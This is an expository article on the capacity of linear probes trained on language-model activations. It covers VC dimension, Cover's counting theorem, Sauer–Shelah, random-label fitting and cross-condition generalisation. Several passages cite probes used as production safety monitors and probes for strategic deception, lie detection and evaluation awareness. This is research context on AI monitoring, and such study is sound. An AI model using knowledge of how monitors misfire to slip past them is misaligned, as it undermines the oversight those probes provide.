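# Shattering and VC dimension of linear probes: what a probe's capacity says about the concepts it finds in model activations

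## What a linear probe is and what it is asked to show

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is true or a user's request is harmful. It places one flat boundary in the space of activations and labels each activation by which side it falls on. Researchers use probes to study what information a network carries, and companies use them to monitor language models during use.

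Linear probes are appealing largely because they are simple. If such a simple classifier can separate true sentences from false ones, the network seems to have done most of the sorting already. But how simple a linear probe is depends on the number of dimensions it works in. A straight line in two dimensions can reproduce very few of the possible ways to label a hundred points, while a flat boundary in several thousand dimensions can reproduce all of them, barring unlucky arrangements of the points. The shattering coefficient and the VC dimension, two quantities from statistical learning theory, measure this capacity by counting labellings. They help to show how much of a probe's success could come from the classifier alone, but they are much less useful for telling whether the probe has found the concept or something that merely correlates with it.

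### From sentences to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding tokens. An activation is the list for one token after one layer, written as a vector x with d entries. In Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, d is 4,096 and there are 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. Most studies use one vector per sentence at each layer, either the last token's activation or the average over all tokens.

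In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) followed the usual procedure to build probes that detect ambition. They used a language model to write 11,854 short passages in pairs, one expressing ambition and the other with the same sentence structure but no ambition. They fed every passage to Llama-3-8B and recorded its activations at each layer. Then they split the passages into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing, and fitted a separate probe at each layer without changing the network. The probe at layer 15 classified 91% of the test passages correctly. When the team randomised the training labels and refitted, accuracy on the real test labels fell to about 50%, which is chance.

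The 91% is held-out accuracy, measured on examples not used to train or choose the probe. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers at many points in the model. Language researchers had used similar classifiers since 2015, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

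Companies now run probes on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a safeguard in which a linear probe screens every exchange with Claude models and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute. The paper behind it, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports a probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 joined end to end, so d is far larger than it would be for any single layer. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes against cyber misuse in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their findings informed the monitors on user-facing versions of Gemini. Some monitors of this kind are no longer linear. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear readout with a small recurrent network of about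 350,000 parameters. Linear probes remain common in research. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used them to look for signs that a model distinguishes a test from real use.

### Choosing the boundary

The probe gives an activation x the label sign(w·x + b), where w is a vector of d weights, w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and b is a number. The points where w·x + b = 0 form a hyperplane, the counterpart of a line in the plane. The vector w is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and changing b shifts the hyperplane without rotating it. A method's probe family is the set of classifiers it can choose from. Three methods of choosing are standard. Below, the label yᵢ of training example xᵢ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent.

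Logistic regression turns w·x + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−(w·x + b))), and fits w and b to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) over the training examples. If a hyperplane separates the labels perfectly, the sum has no minimum, because doubling a separating w and b always moves every predicted probability closer to 0 or 1 and makes the sum smaller. Practitioners therefore add a penalty on the length of w, and the strength of the penalty affects which separating hyperplane they get.

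A linear support vector machine chooses the hyperplane with the widest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. For separable labels, it finds the shortest w that satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example, and the margin is then 1/‖w‖. The soft-margin version allows examples to violate this constraint but adds a penalty that grows with the size of the violation.

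Difference-in-means averages the activations of each class to get μ₊ and μ₋, then sets w = μ₊ − μ₋ without any search. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) follows the usual practice of putting the cut-off halfway between the two averages, so b = −w·(μ₊ + μ₋)/2. A common variant, linear discriminant analysis, uses w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class.

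These methods can find different directions even on the same data. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, compared all three on social-media questions after compressing the activations to 64 dimensions. Logistic regression and the support vector machine gave almost the same w, with a cosine similarity near 1, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity between difference-in-means and either of them was mostly below 0.7 on Twitter data and near 0.5 on Reddit data. How well the classes separate seems to matter. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic regression and difference-in-means had a similarity of 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model but only 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. Difference-in-means depends only on the two class averages,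 while logistic regression adjusts the boundary to individual examples. This lets logistic regression find a better boundary, but also makes it more able to fit peculiarities of those examples.

### A hundred sentences in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a researcher wants a truth probe for a model as wide as Llama-3-8B and has 100 labelled sentences to fit it, 50 true and 50 false, not counting any test sentences. At one layer, the data are 100 points in a space of d = 4,096 dimensions, or about 41 dimensions per example.

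Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples, because verified cases of a model misbehaving may be rare. They used 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for dishonesty. By contrast, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, had between 280 and 600 training examples per dimension.

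The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, but 100 sentences impose only 100 conditions on them, so the weights in logistic regression without a penalty will almost certainly grow without limit. In linear discriminant analysis, the matrix Σ has 4,096 rows, but 100 points in two classes can give it a rank of at most 98, so it has no inverse until the researcher adds a small correction.

### Four claims behind one score

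A researcher who reports a high score for this probe could be claiming that the labels are linearly separable in the sample, that the probe predicts new examples, that it tracks truth rather than a correlate of it, or that the network uses the concept of truth.

Separability means only that some hyperplane classifies all 100 training sentences correctly. In the running case, this is almost no evidence that the activations encode the concept, because such a hyperplane would very probably exist even if the researcher had assigned the labels at random. Alain and Bengio warned that probes overfit when there are too many features, and that their measurements would then be meaningless.

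Held-out accuracy is evidence that a probe can predict labels for new examples, but usually only for examples from the same source as its training data. Abdelwahab and colleagues caution that their test accuracy may be misleading because one language model wrote all their passages from the same prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

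It is harder to establish that the probe tracks the concept. A probe can reach high accuracy by using a correlate, a property that predicts the labels in the data without being the concept. In the ambition study, averaged word embeddings gave 87% accuracy before any layer had processed them, so vocabulary alone accounted for most of the probes' accuracy. Probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) notes that its probe may partly detect text about deception, whether or not anyone is deceiving. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that truth correlated strongly with compliance, meaning that the model follows its instructions, and found evidence that some earlier lie detectors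 had relied on confounders of this kind.

A network can carry information that no later step uses. Barez and colleagues describe this as leftover information from earlier processing. They recommend testing for use with an intervention, such as removing the direction w from the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. However, a high score does not identify a single direction to remove. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports two directions, computed from class means by different procedures, that were about 73 degrees apart and detected harmful intent almost equally well.

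A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%, because the information was in a form that no hyperplane could separate.

Which of the four claims someone needs depends on what they want the probe for. A company that screens traffic doesn't need the claim about use, because its probe only has to flag the right requests. But the probe does have to keep predicting correctly on the company's own traffic, which will contain many innocent requests that sound dangerous. Someone who wants to say that a model "knows" it is lying has to show much more than that.

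### Accidents and correlates

There are two quite different ways for a high score to mislead.

A probe can separate its training sentences by chance. Suppose the researcher labels the 100 sentences "true" or "false" at random and compares the two groups on each of the 4,096 entries of the activation, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. About 205 entries will appear to distinguish the groups. A fitting method can combine many such coincidences into a hyperplane that makes no mistakes on the training sentences. The coincidences do not hold for new sentences, so accuracy on those drops to 50%.

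Held-out sentences are therefore a remedy only if they play no part in training the probe or choosing it. A probe that is no better than chance gets at least 15 of 20 held-out sentences right about 2% of the time. If a researcher fits such a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the best score, the chance that it is at least 15 would be 49% if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 2%.

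The other way is a correlate that runs through the whole data distribution. Suppose the sentences' writers usually made the false ones by inserting "not", so that negation matches the label in 95% of all sentences from that source. A probe that responds only to negation will score about 95% on both the training sentences and fresh ones. Testing it on a million more sentences from the same source would only make that estimate more precise. On sentences where the pattern is reversed, with "not" in 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, the same probe scores 5%. Reducing its capacity would not help, because a probe with one weight, on an entry that encodes negation, makes the same mistakes as a probe with 4,096.

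A correlate can also affect a probe's output without reducing its accuracy. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives an example. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when it praises the food and 0 otherwise. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second probe's output is 0 or 0.5 when the review does not praise the service, and 1 or 1.5 when it does. With a cut-off at 0.75, both probes label every review correctly, and both have an AUROC of 1, so no amount of held-out data will distinguish them by accuracy. But if only the sentence about the food is rewritten so that N changes, the second probe's output shifts by 0.5, half the distance between the classes, while the first probe's output stays the same.

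## The shattering coefficient and VC dimension of linear probes

A probe can separate its training sentences by accident more easily when its family of probes can produce more labellings. A labelling assigns one of two labels to every example in a set, so n examples have 2^n possible labellings. A hundred sentences have about 1.27 × 10^30.

A family shatters a set of points if it can reproduce every labelling of that set. The shattering coefficient, or growth function, is the largest number of labellings the family can produce on any n points. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the family can shatter, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. VC stands for Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the theory from the late 1960s.

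### Three and four points in a plane

In two dimensions, a linear probe is a line plus a choice of which side counts as positive. *VC Dimension and PAC Learnability* (Sorrell, 2026) goes through the eight ways to label three points that do not lie on one line. If all three points have the same label, any line that leaves them all on one side works. If one point's label differs from the other two, a line can pass between that point and the opposite side of the triangle the points form. These cases cover all eight labellings, so lines shatter the set.

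If three points lie on a common line, no separating line can give the middle point one label and both end points the other, so two of the eight labellings fail. The shattering coefficient for n = 3 is still 8, because it counts the labellings possible for the best arrangement of n points.

Lines cannot shatter any set of four points. Suppose that no three of the points lie on a line. If they form a four-sided figure whose diagonals cross, no line can separate the ends of one diagonal from the ends of the other, because each diagonal would have to lie entirely on its own side of the line, and the diagonals share a point. This rules out two labellings, one the reverse of the other. If one point instead lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the two labellings that fail are those that give the inner point one label and the three corners the other. In both cases, 14 of the 16 labellings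 are separable. The VC dimension of lines in a plane is 3.

### Why the VC dimension is d + 1

The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions for affine probes, the usual kind, in which training fits both the weights w and the offset b. To make the proof easier, we put a 1 in front of each activation to get x̃ = (1, x), and b in front of the weights to get β = (b, w), so that w·x + b = β·x̃. Points are affinely independent if none of the extended vectors x̃ is a weighted sum of the others. For three points in a plane, this means they don't lie on a line.

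The VC dimension is at least d + 1 because linear probes can shatter any d + 1 affinely independent points. Stacking the points' extended vectors as rows gives a square matrix M, which is invertible because the points are affinely independent. For any list y of labels, each +1 or −1, the probe β = M⁻¹y gives every point a score equal to its label. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) works through a simple case with the origin, labelled y₀, and the d points that have a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, labelled y₁ to y_d. Setting b = y₀/2 and wᵢ = yᵢ − b gives the origin a score of y₀/2 and each other point a score of yᵢ, so every score has the same sign as its label.

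To show that it is no more than d + 1, take any d + 2 points. Their extended vectors have only d + 1 entries each, so one of them must be a weighted sum of the rest:

x̃_{d+2} = α₁x̃₁ + … + α_{d+1}x̃_{d+1}.

Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, uses these weights to construct a labelling that no probe can produce. Each of the first d + 1 points gets the sign of its α as its label, and the last point gets −1. If a probe labels the first d + 1 points correctly, each nonzero α_k has the same sign as the score of its point, so their product is positive. The score of the last point is the sum of these products, so the probe labels that point +1 instead of −1.

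For the corners of a square, for example, the extended vector of (1, 1) equals that of (1, 0) plus that of (0, 1) minus that of (0, 0). The construction therefore labels (1, 0) and (0, 1) positive and the other two corners negative, which is the labelling by diagonals that no line can produce.

A linear probe on one layer of Llama-3-8B has a VC dimension of 4,097, and a probe on all 32 layers joined end to end would have one of 131,073. The argument with M also works for fewer than d + 1 points, so in the running example, every labelling of the 100 sentences is separable if their activations are affinely independent.

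Some published probes fall in this range. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model represents possible continuations before choosing one, trained a probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376-dimensional activations. If that many points are affinely independent, a hyperplane can fit any two-way labelling of them. The paper reports that its probes can overfit substantially. On one of its control measures, the score rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.752 with 852. These sample sizes are all far below the VC dimension, so training accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of the improvement.

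### Counting the separable labellings

The VC dimension gives the point at which a family first falls short of 2^n labellings, but not how far short it falls for larger sets. The engineer Thomas Cover answered that for linear classifiers. His result requires points in general position, which for affine probes means that every group of up to d + 1 points is affinely independent. In a plane, this amounts to having no three points on a line. Any n such points have exactly

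2 · Σ_{k=0..d} C(n − 1, k)

separable labellings, where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from a. Cover's theorem usually carries the date of his 1965 paper, but a proof already appears in Cover (1964), *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry back to Jakob Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who extended the result to d dimensions.

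The formula comes from adding one point at a time, as Orhan (2014) explains in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Write N(n, d) for the number of separable labellings of n points, and add a new point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a tiny shift of the hyperplane then puts the point on either side. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend both ways is N(n, d − 1). This gives

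N(n + 1, d) = N(n, d) + N(n, d − 1).

Three points in general position in a plane have 8 separable labellings, and three distinct points on a line have 6. Four points in a plane therefore have 8 + 6 = 14, which matches the count by hand. Four distinct points on a line have 8, so five points in a plane have 14 + 8 = 22 separable labellings out of 32. Each number is the sum of two earlier ones, as in Pascal's triangle, so the general formula is a sum of binomial coefficients.

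*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) includes a proof that Cover's count is an upper limit for any arrangement of n points, including those not in general position. The count is therefore exactly the shattering coefficient of affine probes. For 100 points in a plane, it is 9,902 out of about 1.27 × 10^30 possible labelings.

Dividing the count by 2^n gives the proportion of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For d = 4,096, the results are as follows.

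| Points in general position | Average number of heads | Standard deviation | Chance of at most 4,096 heads, or proportion of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,097 | 2,048 | 32.0 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 3,999.5 | 44.7 | 98.5% |
| 8,194 | 4,096.5 | 45.3 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 4,199.5 | 45.8 | 1.2% |
| 9,000 | 4,499.5 | 47.4 | about 1 in 10^17 |

With 8,000 points there are 7,999 tosses, and the limit of 4,096 heads is about 2.17 standard deviations above the mean. In a normal distribution, 98.5% of the probability lies below that level. With 8,194 points there are 8,193 tosses, so exactly one of "at most 4,096 heads" and "at most 4,096 tails" must happen. The two are equally likely, so each has probability one half.

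The probability that a hyperplane can separate randomly labeled points in general position falls steeply, from close to 1 at 8,000 points to close to 0 at 8,400. If the points are added one at a time, the largest number that can still be separated is 8,194 on average, by Cover's argument.

### The Sauer–Shelah bound

Most families have no exact formula like Cover's. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a limit that depends only on the VC dimension. If a family has VC dimension D, its shattering coefficient is at most

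Σ_{i=0..D} C(n, i),

which is no more than (en/D)^D when n ≥ D, where e is about 2.718. So a family either shatters some set of every size or produces a number of labellings that eventually grows only as a power of n. There is nothing in between.

Younes derives this from Alain Pajor's lemma that, on any finite set, a family produces at most as many labellings as the number of subsets it shatters, counting the empty set. The proof is by induction. If the family can label some point both ways, its labellings split into those that make the point positive and those that make it negative. By induction, each half shatters at least as many subsets of the remaining points as it has labellings. If both halves shatter the same subset, the whole family shatters that subset both with and without the extra point, so it can be counted twice. Since no shattered subset has more than D points, the number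 of labellings is at most the number of subsets with D or fewer points.

For four points in a plane, the bound is 1 + 4 + 6 + 4 = 15, and the true number is 14. For 100 points in a plane, the bound is 166,751, and the true number is 9,902. For 8,194 points in 4,096 dimensions, the bound allows 50.4% of labellings, and the true figure is 50%. The simpler expression (en/D)^D is a much worse bound in this range. Until there are about 12,500 points, it exceeds the total number of labellings and so rules none of them out.

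### The first failure and the halfway point

The VC dimension understates how many randomly labelled points a probe can usually fit. With 4,098 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, one more than the VC dimension, Cover's count of separable labellings is 2^4,098 − 2, so only two labellings are impossible. The separation capacity, the number of points beyond which most labellings stop being separable, is 2(d + 1), or 8,194 here. Cover summarised this as two patterns per adjustable weight, counting b as a weight.

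Suppose a researcher compresses the activations of the 100 sentences to 64 dimensions, the number Yao and colleagues used to compare probes. The VC dimension falls to 65, so the probe can no longer shatter 100 points. But it can still fit a random labeling of them perfectly with probability 99.9%, the chance of at most 64 heads in 99 fair coin tosses. So a perfect fit may mean nothing even when the probe is small and the number of sentences exceeds its VC dimension.

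The two quantities also refer to different sets of points. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) describes the VC dimension as an existential threshold and the separation capacity as a universal one. A VC dimension of 3 means that lines shatter at least one set of three points, but not necessarily every such set. For example, they cannot shatter three points that lie on a line. The separation capacity applies to almost all sets, in the sense that points drawn independently from a smooth distribution are in general position with probability 1. Real activations can have more linear dependence than points in general position, which reduces the number of labellings that a probe can produce.

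### Isolating one example

A probe isolates an example if its hyperplane separates that example from all the others. Isolating each of n examples in turn produces n of the 2^n labellings that shattering requires.

A linear probe can isolate any one of a set of distinct points on a sphere. Language models repeatedly normalise their activations, often with RMSNorm, which divides each activation by the root mean square of its entries. This gives every activation a length of √d, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added to avoid division by zero. To isolate one of these activations, x, a probe can use x itself as the weight vector. The score of x is then x·x = d, and any different activation of the same length has a lower score, so a cut-off between d and the next highest score isolates x. This works for any number of distinct points in two or more dimensions.

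After normalising, the model multiplies each entry by a learned factor, known as the gain. *Traveling Words* (2023) describes how this stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. If no factor is zero, dividing each probe weight by the matching factor cancels the stretching, so exactly the same labellings remain separable. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them, which confines the activations to a subspace with one fewer dimension. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that Cover's theorem still applies within such a subspace, with the smaller dimension in the formula. For d = 4,096, the separation capacity falls from 8,194 to 8,192.

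Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023) found in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* that isolation matters in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Each token has a vector called a key, and the model gives most weight to the key that scores highest. A key in the interior of the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them) can never score highest. They trained a small language model with d = 8 on Wikipedia. Without LayerNorm's rescaling step, between 32% and 51% of the keys in each layer could never score highest. With rescaling, the proportion was zero. They expect the effect to be less important in large models, because a vector rarely falls inside the convex hull of others in many dimensions.

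Lines don't necessarily shatter a set of points just because they can separate each point from the rest. For example, a line can isolate any one of 100 points on a circle, but lines produce only 9,902 of the 2^100 possible labellings. They can't shatter even four of the points, because no line can produce labels that alternate around the circle.

Isolation matters for probes trained on very few positive examples, such as those of Tyagi and Heimersheim. With only one positive example and normalised activations, some hyperplane always separates it from the negatives, even in two dimensions, so only the probe's performance on other positive examples is informative.

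### Comparing probe families

Logistic regression, support vector machines, linear discriminant analysis and difference-in-means all produce probes from the full family of affine probes, so they have the same VC dimension. Researchers can reduce it by restricting the family. The table compares five families for d = 4,096.

| Probe family | What training can change | VC dimension | Value for d = 4,096 |
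|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction with a threshold | b | 1 | 1 |
| k fixed coordinates | k weights and b | k + 1 | 17 for k = 16 |
| k-sparse, coordinates freely chosen | which k coordinates, their weights, and b | roughly k·log₂(d/k) | 144 to 302 for k = 16 |
| Full affine probe | d weights and b | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Multilayer probe with 64 hidden ReLU units | 262,273 weights and offsets | no exact formula | from 4,097 to about 7 million |

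A fixed direction w orders the points by w·x, and the threshold b can only divide that order into an upper part and a lower part. No threshold can label the higher of two points negative and the lower one positive, so the VC dimension is 1. For 100 sentences, the family can produce at most 101 of the 1.27 × 10^30 possible labellings. A perfect score by chance would be practically impossible, though a direction that encoded negation could still achieve one on sentences where "not" marked the false ones. If training can also choose which side of the threshold counts as positive, the VC dimension is 2. These limits apply only if the direction is chosen without using the labels in the sample. A researcher who finds w by fitting those labels and then adjusts b has used the full affine family.

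A probe restricted to 16 entries of the activation, chosen before seeing the labels, is an affine probe in 16 dimensions.

If training chooses which 16 entries to use, capacity rises several times over. Even a probe with a single nonzero weight and no offset can shatter 13 points in 4,096 dimensions if training chooses where to put the weight. Suppose the points' entries are all +1 or −1, and each coordinate has a different pattern of signs across the 13 points, always with +1 for the first point. There are 2^12 = 4,096 such patterns, so each one appears on exactly one coordinate. Any labelling of the 13 points then matches one of the coordinates, either directly or with every sign reversed, and a weight of +1 or −1 on that coordinate reproduces the labelling.

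The same trick extends to k weights. For k = 16, we split the 4,096 coordinates into 16 blocks of 256 and give each block its own 9 points, which are zero in all the other blocks. Probes with one weight per block shatter all 144 points. This matches the lower bound k·log₂(2d/k) in *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (2017). Its upper bound, 2k·log₂(de/k), is about 302 here and comes from multiplying the number of ways to choose the coordinates by the Sauer–Shelah limit for each choice. *An Approach to One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2017) gives the same lower bound in this case and a looser upper bound of 430. These results are for probes without an offset, but the VC dimension of 16-sparse probes stays between 144 and 302 when we add an offset b.

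*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested sparse probes on the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a list in which only a few entries are active. For most types of autoencoder, accuracy levelled off at around 10 features and came close to that of a probe on the whole activation. Sparse probes on the activation's original entries needed more dimensions. Even when a sparse probe has only 10 nonzero weights, its capacity depends on how many features the training method could choose from.

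In the table's example of a multilayer probe, each of 64 hidden units computes its own weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). A final linear classifier then combines the 64 outputs. Two such units can reproduce any linear score, because ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) = s, so the probe's VC dimension is at least the linear probe's 4,097. Sorrell gives an upper bound proportional to W·L·log W for a network with W weights and L layers, and an explicit version in Younes's book yields about 7 million for this example. These bounds are so far apart that the VC dimension is of little practical use for comparing a particular multilayer probe with a linear one.

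Cover also showed that his count applies to curved boundaries when the score is linear in the adjustable weights. One example is a quadratic probe, which uses all products of pairs of entries as extra inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, this probe has 8,394,753 adjustable numbers, and its VC dimension is exactly the same.

### One parameter, unlimited capacity

In several of these families, the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters. That is a feature of linear scores and not a general rule. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* discusses a classifier of single numbers with only one parameter, ω:

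f(x) = sign(sin(ωx)).

As ω increases, the sine wave oscillates faster, and for suitable points, every labeling is produced by some value of ω. A standard choice of points is x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0.01, x₃ = 0.001 and so on. The matching ω is π plus 10^i·π for every point i with a negative label. For the labels +, −, +, only the second point is negative, so ω = π + 100π = 101π. The classifier then computes the sines of 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, which are positive, negative and positive. This construction works for any number of points and any labels, so the VC dimension is infinite.

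The digits of ω encode the labels. If a computer stores ω in 32 bits, there are at most 2^32 different classifiers, so they cannot shatter more than 32 points.

Extra parameters can also leave the VC dimension unchanged. Without its ReLU, the multilayer probe in the table would output a weighted sum of weighted sums, which reduces to w·x + b. It would still have 262,273 parameters, but its VC dimension would be 4,097, the same as a linear probe's.

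### Difference-in-means with random labels

In high dimensions, difference-in-means fits random labels even though it does not search for a separating hyperplane.

With n training examples divided equally between the classes, w = μ₊ − μ₋ is the same as (2/n)·Σ yᵢxᵢ. Every training example is therefore part of w, with the sign of its own label. The score of example j, leaving out the offset, is

w·x_j = (2/n)·(y_j‖x_j‖² + Σ_{i≠j} yᵢ xᵢ·x_j).

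The term y_j‖x_j‖² always pushes the example towards its own label, even if that label is meaningless. The remaining sum comes from the example's overlap with the other examples. If the entries of the activations are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, then ‖x_j‖² is about d, and with random labels the remaining sum has a standard deviation of about √(nd). The push towards the example's own label is therefore about √(d/n) times that standard deviation.

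For 100 sentences in 4,096 dimensions, this factor is 6.4. The probe would misclassify a sentence only if the overlaps were more than six standard deviations from their average, so it will almost certainly classify all 100 correctly, even though the labels are random. New sentences contributed nothing to w, so they lack the term that favours the right label.

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* (2023) examines the same sum, Σ yᵢxᵢ, on data with some wrong labels. It finds that the sum can fit even the wrong labels if d is far above n² and the classes are not too far apart. In the running example n² is 10,000, so d is too small to meet this condition, but the calculation for independent entries shows that a much smaller d can be enough.

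Difference-in-means fits random labels less well as n grows. Under the same assumptions, it would correctly classify about 98% of 1,000 randomly labelled training examples and about 84% of 4,000. A hyperplane that separates all 4,000 still exists, since 4,000 is below the VC dimension, and logistic regression without a penalty would find one.

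## Reading many concepts from the same activations

When we count labellings, we treat every example as a separate point. Many experiments instead use a few conditions and collect many examples of each. Suppose a researcher writes sentences that are true or false, with or without "not", and about cities or animals. This makes eight conditions, and a truth probe has to separate the four true conditions from the four false ones.

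There are 70 ways to choose four conditions out of eight. Choosing the other four gives the same division, so there are 35 balanced groupings. Three of them match truth, negation and topic. A few others have a simple description, such as "true sentences with 'not' and false sentences without it", but most are arbitrary.

### Shattering dimensionality

Neuroscientists use such groupings to describe recorded neural activity. They train a linear classifier on each grouping, score it on held-out trials from the same conditions, and average the results. Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, call this average the shattering dimensionality. It builds on work by Rigotti and colleagues, who in 2013 estimated how many groupings a linear classifier could decode from neurons in monkeys'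 prefrontal cortex. Bernardi and colleagues used the average in 2020. Despite its name, the measure is an accuracy, where 0.5 means the classifiers do no better than chance and 1 means they decode every grouping perfectly.

The VC dimension, by contrast, describes only the probe family and involves no held-out data. For 4,096-dimensional activations it is 4,097, even if the activations are pure noise. With 160 activations, 20 per condition, training accuracy could be 100% for every grouping, whatever the network had computed. The shattering dimensionality could still be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, because it depends on how far apart the conditions are compared with how much sentences vary within each condition.

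Because the held-out sentences come from the same eight conditions as the training sentences, a classifier can score well by learning which side each condition belongs to, without finding anything the four conditions on one side have in common.

### Cube corners and scattered points

Suppose sentences in the same condition have almost identical activations, so each condition is effectively one point. Suppose also that the activation is a sum of three parts, one each for truth, negation and topic. If changing any one variable moves the activation by the same distance, and the three directions are perpendicular, the eight conditions are the corners of a cube.

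Planes can separate only 7 of the 35 groupings of a cube's corners into two sets of four. Three of these are truth, negation and topic, each of which divides the cube into two opposite faces. The other four put one corner and its three neighbours on the same side. No plane can separate true sentences with "not" and false sentences without it from the rest, because viewed along the topic axis, the cube is a square whose diagonally opposite corners share a label. For the 28 groupings that no plane can separate, the best plane still gets 7 of the 8 corners right in 24 cases and 6 of the 8 in the other 4. The average accuracy over all 35 groupings is about 0.89, so a shattering dimensionality well above chance does not mean that most groupings are separable.

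Now suppose the activations for the eight conditions are perpendicular unit vectors e₁ to e₈. For any labels yᵢ, the weight vector w = Σ yᵢeᵢ gives every condition a score equal to its label, so all 35 groupings are separable. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a network that stored an arbitrary pattern for each condition would come close to this arrangement.

Neurons that respond to nonlinear combinations of variables can spread the cube's eight points across more dimensions. If every neuron responds to a weighted sum of truth, negation and topic, the points span at most three dimensions. A neuron that is active only for sentences that are both true and negated adds a fourth. Neurons for the other two pairs and for all three variables together bring the total to seven, enough to make the eight points affinely independent. *Distributed processing of color and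 form in the visual cortex* describes recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex that fit this account, with higher dimensionality when single neurons responded to nonlinear mixtures of conditions.

Neuroscientists also measure dimensionality without a classifier. In *Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity*, Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016) use 1/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the share of the variance along the i-th principal component. By this measure the cube has 3 dimensions and the scattered points have 7.

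### Training on some conditions and testing on others

Cross-condition generalisation performance is a classifier's accuracy on conditions not in its training data. For example, the researcher could train the truth probe on sentences about cities and test it on sentences about animals. A more thorough version is to hold out one true and one false condition, train on the other six, and average the accuracy over all 16 possible held-out pairs.

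In the cube, the truth probe transfers perfectly. The six training corners always include a pair that differs only in truth. The gap between the two classes is narrowest along the edge joining this pair, so the hyperplane with the widest margin is perpendicular to the truth axis and also classifies the two missing corners correctly.

When the points are scattered, a probe does not transfer to held-out conditions. Let e₁ to e₄ be the true conditions and e₅ to e₈ the false ones, and hold out e₄ and e₈. By symmetry, the hyperplane with the widest margin has w proportional to e₁ + e₂ + e₃ − e₅ − e₆ − e₇ and b = 0. Both held-out conditions then have a score of 0, exactly on the boundary, so any noise in the activations makes their predicted labels random. The same is true of every other grouping.

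The parallelism score measures the geometry more directly. To compute it for truth, the researcher pairs each true condition with a false one and subtracts the average activations within each pair, which gives four differences. The score is the average cosine similarity between these differences, using the pairing that makes it highest.

| | Corners of a cube | Scattered points |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that the points span | 3 | 7 |
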